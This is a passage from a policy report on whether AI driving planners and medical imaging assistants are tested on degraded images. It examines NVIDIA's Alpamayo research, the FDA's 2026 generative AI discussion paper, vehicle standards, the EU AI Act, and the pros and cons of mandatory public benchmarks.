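Employees of at least four companies have written research on driving models and degraded images. Staff at NVIDIA, Great Wall Motor and Geely worked on *Lost in Fog*, *GWMDriveVLA* and *Hidden Hazards*. The study by Mammen and colleagues has four authors, two of whom list Mercedes-Benz as an employer. People at these companies therefore know that degraded images can cause problems, but this does not show what the teams responsible for releases know or do.

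A test becomes release evidence when a company uses it to decide whether to ship. Ideally, the company would test the version it plans to release against a limit set in advance, and hold it back if it failed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not describe such a decision in *Lost in Fog*. They found that each 10-unit increase in noise strength added about 0.05 metres to the path error, and they offer this as a formula for "deployment risk assessment". The formula is based on only four noise levels, and the paper sets no limit beyond which a car should stop driving itself.

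Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested a different kind of model from the one NVIDIA intends for cars. According to NVIDIA, the published Alpamayo models run in data centres, where developers use them as teachers to train smaller models for the car, a process called distillation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that it is not yet known how robust the distilled models are. A distilled model might inherit the teacher's weaknesses, or it might cope better if its developers also trained it on degraded images.

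The Mercedes-Benz connection is even weaker evidence about a release. Mammen and colleagues included Alpamayo 1.5 partly for its "production-oriented design", and tested only models with at most 10 billion parameters because a car needs fast answers. Mercedes-Benz is a partner in NVIDIA's wider DRIVE platform, but NVIDIA warns against assuming that DRIVE partners use Alpamayo. The study does not show that Mercedes-Benz plans to put the model in a car, or that the results affected any product.

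Affiliation can bias research in either direction. The Great Wall team compared its own planner with competitors' and had a reason to want it to do well. NVIDIA's employees reported weaknesses in their employer's model, so they are less likely to have exaggerated them. But companies may stop employees from publishing worse results, so four published papers can't be treated as a fair sample of what developers have found.

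*Lost in Fog* conflicts with how NVIDIA presents Alpamayo. In the August 2026 announcement, NVIDIA offers the system's written explanations as support for safety work under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles. But those explanations stayed just as confident when the images were poor, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj add that the explanation and the path may both depend on the same internal information without one controlling the other. They call this a gap that frameworks such as ISO/PAS 8800 must address. The announcement does not mention the problem. Explanations could still help engineers who check them against the recording after a drive, but they are much less useful as a warning in a car driving through fog.

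### Why a developer might leave out image quality

How much silence reveals depends on how often developers publish such tests when they run them. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before looking at the documents, that a company tested degraded images, and $r$ the probability that it would publish a test it had run. If it publishes nothing, the probability that it ran a test becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}.$$

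Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company tested its system on corrupted images. If companies publish 20 percent of such tests, finding no published result lowers that chance only to 44 percent. If they publish 90 percent, it falls to 9 percent.

Developers probably publish only a small share of their test results, because a short model card can't list everything a company measures. NHTSA, for example, had to ask Tesla for details of its software that detects poor camera images. Almost any developer that reports no results could therefore plausibly have tested its system confidentially, but the public documents can't confirm it.

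NVIDIA has recordings in bad weather and includes them in its evaluation, so it could calculate separate scores for fog or darkness if it has labelled those scenes. It may have done so and kept the results private, or it may have looked only at the average. A company might also leave out a result because it was bad. The public documents don't show which of these explanations is correct.

Waymo might give little weight to a camera-only benchmark because its cars also use other sensors. The abstract of a talk by Waymo's Chen Wu at the Embedded Vision Summit in May 2026 lists lidar, radar and audio alongside vision. Fog that obscures a camera's view may leave radar working, so a test that corrupts only camera images is weak evidence of how the whole car would perform.

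This explanation does not work for the Alpamayo models themselves. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super receives camera images, text and a record of the car's motion. Its training and test recordings may come from cars with other sensors, and a finished car may use radar to override a bad plan. But the model has no radar data when it plans the path, so a test with degraded camera images would be directly relevant to it.

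NVIDIA might also consider the existing corruption benchmarks a poor match for its product. It could reasonably object to DriveBench, which covers only 200 road scenes and has an unreliable grader. It can't object to question-answering tests in general, since it advertises its LingoQA rank and offers question answering as one of its product's functions. In November 2025, NVIDIA planned to evaluate Alpamayo on more public benchmarks. Of the four evaluations in its August 2026 fact sheet, only LingoQA uses neither NVIDIA's own data nor its simulation.

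There may also be no finished product to test yet. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. It says in its model cards that further testing for each use is up to the companies that build the models into their systems. Tests of the actual car in fog would then belong in a carmaker's safety case, which the carmaker might not publish. This division of work is reasonable if the carmaker does the tests, but it gives the public no evidence that anyone has done them.

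The last possibility is that nobody tested degraded images at all. *Lost in Fog* shows that someone had tested the first Alpamayo model on them by 2026, but not whether anyone had done so before its release in December 2025. For Alpamayo 2 Super, the documents don't show whether such a test was never run or was run privately.

The clearest hint of a missing test concerns lost cameras. In the model cards for Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA states that it "only tested" the model with four cameras and a fixed image size and timing. Yet it advertises that Alpamayo 1.5 can work with different numbers of cameras. Taken literally, the Alpamayo 1.5 card means that NVIDIA released this ability without testing it, and so never checked what happens when a camera drops out. But the sentence is identical in both cards, so NVIDIA may have copied it from the old one without updating it.

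## What regulators and standards ask for

Developers might publish more about how their systems handle degraded images if regulators made publication a condition of sale. None of the rules and standards described here requires a particular score on a public corrupted-image benchmark. Several call for evidence of robustness in general terms, which a developer could supply with a corruption test, a track test or recordings from bad weather. The FDA has discussed benchmarks for conversational medical systems in some detail, but so far only in questions to the public.

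### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not binding, and the agency explains on the web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

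Binding policy on generative AI devices may be a long way off. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual applications. If it does so again for generative AI, developers would learn more from the first few devices it clears than from the new discussion paper.

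The FDA has traditionally relied on extensive testing across a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering a new approach because it thinks the range may now be too large for that to be practical. The same reasoning applies well to images. The 18 kinds of degradation in MedQ-Deg, at two strengths each, would give 36 versions of a single scan if all of them applied to it. Testing each version with ten wordings of the request would take 360 tests.

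### Risk by independence and consequence

The FDA's proposed scheme classifies each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information that leaves the decision open, to pushing the user towards a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. An assistant that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist would probably rank low on independence but high on consequences,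 because the draft could leave out a collapsed lung.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the medical device standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. A simplified version of that calculation is

$$\text{expected harm}=P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{wrong})\times\text{severity}.$$

On the FDA's grid, the independence axis mainly reflects whether a supervisor has a chance to stop an error, and the consequences axis reflects how severe the harm would be. Neither axis covers how often the system makes errors, which is what image quality mainly affects. Suppose two hospitals use the same assistant in the same way, but it is wrong on 2 percent of scans at one and 6 percent at the other, which has older scanners. The expected harm is three times as high at the second hospital, yet the assistant occupies the same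 place on the grid at both, so only the test evidence could reveal the difference.

The scheme could matter more for people who upload a picture of a scan to a chatbot. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to check an answer. It also holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees about the disclaimer but objects to presuming that patient-facing tools are riskier. It argues that risk depends on the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision. That is reasonable, but there are almost no safeguards when a patient uploads a blurred phone picture that nobody else checks.

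Covington points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. A developer could therefore place a product on the grid and still not know whether to test it on any poor scans.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a premarket competency assessment that borrows from how doctors are examined and licensed. The developer would first run non-clinical benchmarks, which test the device on large sets of prepared cases, and then confirm its performance clinically, using real patients' data or real clinical settings.

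The agency would test "the final user-facing device" in its intended configuration, not the underlying model alone. Most medical benchmark results in this report come from underlying models, so they would not meet that standard. A finished device might reject unreadable scans before the model receives them, which would make it safer than its model's score suggests. It might also shrink every image to save computing time and perform worse as a result.

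Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, depending on the device's use and risk. The table shows the five most relevant to poor images. The last column gives one way to extend each element to poor images, and is not from the FDA.

| Element | What the FDA would probe | Possible test with poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Escalating in time, neither too often nor too rarely | Does the device still flag a collapsed lung on a hazy X-ray? |
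| Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information | Does its confidence fall when the scan is unreadable? |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | Does it ask for another image? |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations | Does the finding change under blur or movement? |
| Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Do patients who can't hold still get worse results? |

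Innolitics' summary of the robustness element is mostly about text and does not mention image quality. The summary is shorter than the paper, so the FDA may mention it elsewhere. Testing with the options in different orders, which is one of the text tests, would still have revealed a failure that matters for poor scans, because whether MedGemma abstains depends on that order.

However, robustness to rewording does not guarantee robustness to blur. A model that answers "normal" for every scan would pass every test of repeated runs, paraphrases and input order. To catch such a model, a test has to change the image and include cases where the right answer changes too.

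According to Innolitics, the FDA names three problems with public benchmarks: contamination, when test material is in a model's training data; saturation, when most models score too high for the test to distinguish them; and lack of representativeness, when the test cases differ from those in real use. Corrupting the images may not fix contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without using the image.

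The agency would expect developers to set their methods and pass criteria in advance. The graders, whether human experts or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device company and the company that built the model being tested. An independent grader can still be unreliable. DriveBench's grader mostly scored other companies' models, yet its score for one answer varied by 26 points depending on the prompt.

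In questions for its advisers, the FDA asked which performance measures suit systems that combine text and images. Its examples included comparing generated text with a reference text and counting the types of errors a device makes. Only counting errors would reliably catch a missing "no", because omitting one word barely changes how much the generated text overlaps with the reference.

### Confirming the result in a clinic

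Benchmarks may not establish how a device performs in real use, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results. A developer could run the device on stored patient data, or run it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The other options are conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, which not every device would need.

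Stored data and shadow deployment would both include real poor scans at the rate they occur, which no corruption benchmark does, but they would include few of them. In a shadow deployment of 2,000 scans, 5 percent of them poor, the device would read only 100 poor scans. If it were wrong on 10 percent of those, the 95 percent margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, compared with just over one point for the good scans. The developer could collect extra poor scans. It could also add corrupted ones, since the FDA would allow synthetic data where real data are scarce.

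Shadow deployment can't test whether a radiologist would catch the device's mistakes, because the radiologist never sees the output. Testing that requires a study in which clinicians use the device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow results would be reliable enough to support an application, including as evidence of how well a device fits the clinic's workflow. An example about workflow would have to show how outputs hidden from clinicians could provide that evidence.

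For many devices, the FDA suggests comparing performance with a panel of clinicians, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. The alternative, according to Innolitics, is a median clinician. On poor images, this choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose each radiologist reads a certain kind of blurred scan correctly 80 percent of the time. If three of them make independent errors, their majority verdict is right with probability

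$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896.$$

A device that is right 85 percent of the time would be more accurate than the typical radiologist but less accurate than the panel. If the blur led all three panel members to make the same mistakes, the panel's advantage would shrink and it would be less useful as a reference.

The FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a system whose outputs vary and whose model may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question comes first, because developers normally derive pass criteria from those requirements. For image quality, a requirement would have to specify which scans the device must read and which it must refuse. Without one, testers cannot judge whether a device that reads or refuses a blurred scan has passed.

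### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if developers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, that monitoring finds failures nobody could predict, and that the change would save those companies money. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

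Monitoring could easily miss a problem with poor images. The FDA mentions clinician review of a sample of the device's outputs as one method. Suppose clinicians check 200 random outputs a month, 5 percent of them from poor scans, and the error rate on poor scans rises from 10 to 30 percent. The expected errors on those ten scans rise from one to three, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the clinicians instead drew 100 of the 200 outputs from poor scans, the expected errors on those scans would rise from 10 to 30, and they would probably notice. Sampling this way requires someone to grade the quality of the scans.

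A separate FDA request for input comes closer to addressing the problem. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency wants ways to detect drift in a device's performance, including changes in its inputs. Worse images from an ageing scanner or a new clinic with untrained staff would be such a change. A hospital could detect this without knowing the right diagnosis for each patient, and so could act well before it found any missed tumours.

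The FDA seemed more sceptical of monitoring a few months earlier. An October 2025 petition asked it to exempt some radiology software from premarket notification (510(k)), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease in images and software that reorders the reading queue. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA refused in a letter dated 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

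The refusal and the August paper are compatible, because the petition sought to drop the review before sale, while the paper would keep that review and discuss how much evidence the review needs. But the concern about variable performance applies equally to a generative model that reads poor scans. If monitoring after sale was too weak to replace the review for simpler software, developers of generative devices should have to explain why it would work better for theirs.

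### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device's performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible, because they consider the companies best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is only partly true for image quality, because the developer can test how blur affects the model, but the hospital knows how often its portable X-ray machine produces blurred images.

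The Chamber rejects the idea of a general "competency". It wants developers to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use, and to report where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't and what uncertainty remains. The Chamber does not mention image quality in this passage, but applying its approach to images would be quite demanding. A developer would have to state the range of image quality for which the device works, and a high average score would not be enough. However, a company could define its conditions so narrowly that they exclude the hard scans.

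The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries in the risk grid. If a small change in a device's description led to much heavier requirements, it argues, companies would design devices to avoid those requirements rather than to reduce risk. Similarly, if the FDA required extra tests only for devices that accept poor scans, a company might declare that its device accepts only good scans without adding a check that rejects poor ones.

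### US rules that already apply to medical images

Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support therefore leaves image-analysis software under device regulation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, for other software, the FDA considers whether it supports a clinician's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the clinician can review the basis for its advice. The guidance helps to decide what counts as a device, but does not cover how to test one on poor images.

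Tools that draft reports from scans will probably count as devices too. The American College of Radiology told an FDA advisory committee that it expects this, and that none of the radiology devices then on the market used generative AI (*ACR Testimony to FDA DHAC on GenAI Oversight*). Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow, clinician-supervised device with a language model through the ordinary 510(k) route. A developer therefore doesn't have to wait for the competency assessment to become policy.

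In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on device software that uses AI. According to the American College of Radiology, it covers risk management over a device's lifetime and the information that manufacturers should share with reviewers, physicians and practices. The request for evidence is general and could include results on poor scans. A brief search did not show whether the FDA has finalised the guidance. Even final FDA guidance documents are only recommendations, although a company that ignores them may face more questions from reviewers.

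### Degraded sensing in vehicle standards

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but can't show a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, estimate the risk, and improve the system or narrow its operational design domain. They must also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet, such as through long test drives.

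A developer whose planner fails in dense fog can therefore exclude dense fog from the domain. This makes the car safer only if it detects when it has entered dense fog and responds sensibly, the ability at issue in the Tesla investigation. A corruption benchmark could help an engineer find trigger conditions, such as the snow that lowered AutoVLA's score by 33 points, but it would not show how often the car encounters them or what happens when it does.

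ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it specify what their training and test data must cover, look for ways the model could fail, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. Neither sets a pass mark on a public image benchmark, so a company can follow them using its own recordings, without publishing anything.

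UN vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them, and an approval authority in those countries checks each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour and required the system to detect obstacles at least 46 metres ahead. The manufacturer also needs a strategy for how the system responds when conditions shorten this distance, such as slowing down, handing control back to the driver or refusing to switch on.

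The stopping-distance formula that shows how early a driver needs a warning also gives the highest safe speed for a given detection distance. If the system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car can drive at up to 54 kilometres an hour when fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres. At 15 metres, the limit falls to 36 kilometres an hour. An engineer therefore needs to know how far away the system can detect an obstacle in fog, which a percentage of correct answers about foggy images does not show. HIDE comes somewhat closer to measuring this because it breaks down its collisions by distance.

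In January 2026, a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving systems, for a vote by its parent body in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to manage safety through an audited process, make a documented case that the system is safe in its operational design domain, pass physical tests and report on the system's performance in use. If the domain includes poor visibility, the manufacturer would need evidence about it, but the draft states this requirement only in general terms. An authority could accept a corruption test as one small part of the safety case.

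The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate possible defects and seek a recall if it finds one that creates an unreasonable risk. None of those standards sets a general requirement for how an automated driving system must perceive the road. A carmaker could therefore sell a car with a VLA planner without showing NHTSA any test results in fog, and would have to justify the system mainly after something had gone wrong.

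Federal standards can still include tests in poor conditions. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes track tests in which the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. The darkness tests use the whole car in a real loss of light, so they show how it performs in the dark with far fewer inferences than a score on darkened images requires. But track tests cover only a handful of situations, which engineers know in advance.

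### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest legal requirement for robustness. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where they operate. A dirty lens or a patient's movement would plausibly count. Providers can meet the robustness requirement partly with backups and fail-safe plans, and they must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

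The article doesn't specify a benchmark, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so later technical standards could include a corruption test. Without one, it is hard to judge what counts as "appropriate", since a provider could cite a three-point drop on mildly blurred scans and a critic could cite a 27-point drop on noisy and pixelated ones.

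The Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to many medical devices but only indirectly to cars. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Most software that helps with diagnosis falls into this group, so Article 15 will apply to it. Vehicles stay under their own approval rules. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to comply with Article 15 directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same indirect arrangement.

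Providers of medical devices do not have to comply yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. The requirement therefore could not have shaped the clinical assistants that hospitals already use, unless their developers prepared early.

The table sorts these texts by what they ask of a developer. Where the FDA's discussion paper is concerned, it relies on Innolitics' summary.

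| Text | Status | Required corruption benchmark | Evidence on degraded input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Not binding | No | Robustness in general, mostly of text |
| FDA draft on AI device software, January 2025 | Recommendations | No | General |
| FDA decision-support guidance, January 2026 | Recommendations | No | Neither |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No | General, tied to the operational design domain |
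| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | No | A strategy for reduced detection distance |
| UN draft on automated driving, January 2026 | Draft | No | General, as part of a safety case |
| US vehicle self-certification | Binding | No | Neither for automated driving as a whole |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable to medical devices | No | General |

### Should regulators adopt a fixed public benchmark?

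The best reason to adopt a required test is that general requirements let each company choose its own. One developer can report that its assistant is robust after testing it on slightly blurred images, and another after testing on scans collected from intensive care, and a hospital can't compare the two results. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes direct comparison on the same data and measures as the main advantage of benchmarks. Buyers would also no longer have to guess why a developer reported nothing, since every developer would have a result.

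Some companies would welcome a standard test. The technology trade group CTA complained to the FDA that no standard protocols exist for proving that generative tools are clinically valid and accurate. In a separate FDA proceeding, Friends of Cancer Research commented on diagnostic tests and argued that well-curated shared reference data could reduce each developer's validation work and make results easier to compare. But it preferred high-level principles to prescriptive criteria, so it was not asking for a single mandatory test.

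The main danger of an official test is that developers would tune their systems to it rather than to conditions in the clinic or on the road. According to the FDA's summary of an advisory meeting, the agency's Dr Badano warned that standard datasets allow large-scale comparison but risk overfitting. This could happen without any cheating. For example, if the official test contained only blur and darkness, Fu and colleagues' DriveBase+, which was trained on both, would appear almost unaffected by bad visibility, even though its performance drops in snow.

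Developers can also improve a score by luck. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a company has ten versions of its assistant, all of which would be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. Each version's score varies by chance with a standard error of about two points. If the company runs all ten and submits the best, and their errors are independent, it can expect a score of about

$$70+1.54\times2.05\approx73.2,$$

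where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The three extra points are as large as the average loss from poor images in MedQ-Deg. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the questions secret and allowing one attempt, but then the benchmark would no longer be fully public.

A pass mark could also reward the wrong behavior. If the rule limited the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, a system that gave every patient the same answer would pass with a drop of zero. A rule based on accuracy under corruption would avoid this but could favor a system that guesses on scans it should refuse. Adding requirements for clean accuracy, a text-only control and correct refusals would fix these problems, but the test would be more complicated and regulators would have to keep it up to date.

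Requiring a fixed test could also be the wrong response. Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Institute, a health policy think tank, accepts that AI devices may fail to generalise from their training data, but warns against responses that impair progress or mandate something ineffective. His warning applies here because nobody has shown that a better score on corrupted medical images leads to fewer missed diagnoses. A company that spends its testing budget on a weak official benchmark has less to spend on a study with radiologists.

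How serious this is depends on what happens after a device fails the test. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are unsafe on poor images, and 70 percent of the unsafe devices and 20 percent of the safe ones fail a benchmark.

| | Unsafe devices | Safe devices |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the benchmark | 14 | 16 |
| Pass the benchmark | 6 | 64 |

If regulators banned every device that failed the benchmark, more than half of the banned devices would be safe, and six unsafe ones would still go on sale with an official pass. If failing only led to closer study, the benchmark would be quite useful, because regulators would examine 30 devices that include most of the unsafe ones. The six unsafe devices that passed would remain a problem, particularly if buyers took the pass as proof of safety.

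Regulators could instead keep the test method the same but change the images each time. The developer would declare the conditions in which the system works, and an independent body would test it on new images from those conditions and from just beyond them. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether outside organisations could maintain evaluation datasets and run parts of the assessment. Results would be harder to compare from year to year, and someone would have to pay for new scans and expert labels. But it would be much harder for developers to train for the test without also improving how the system handles poor images.

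For cars, such a scheme would make more sense if it used a moving vehicle instead of written questions. A track operator can spray a lens with dirt, aim a lamp at a camera or fill a hall with artificial fog, and measure whether the car slows down in time. These tests are expensive and cover few situations, so developers would still need simulation and recorded images to choose which conditions to test. Image benchmarks are better suited to that earlier stage than to approval decisions.
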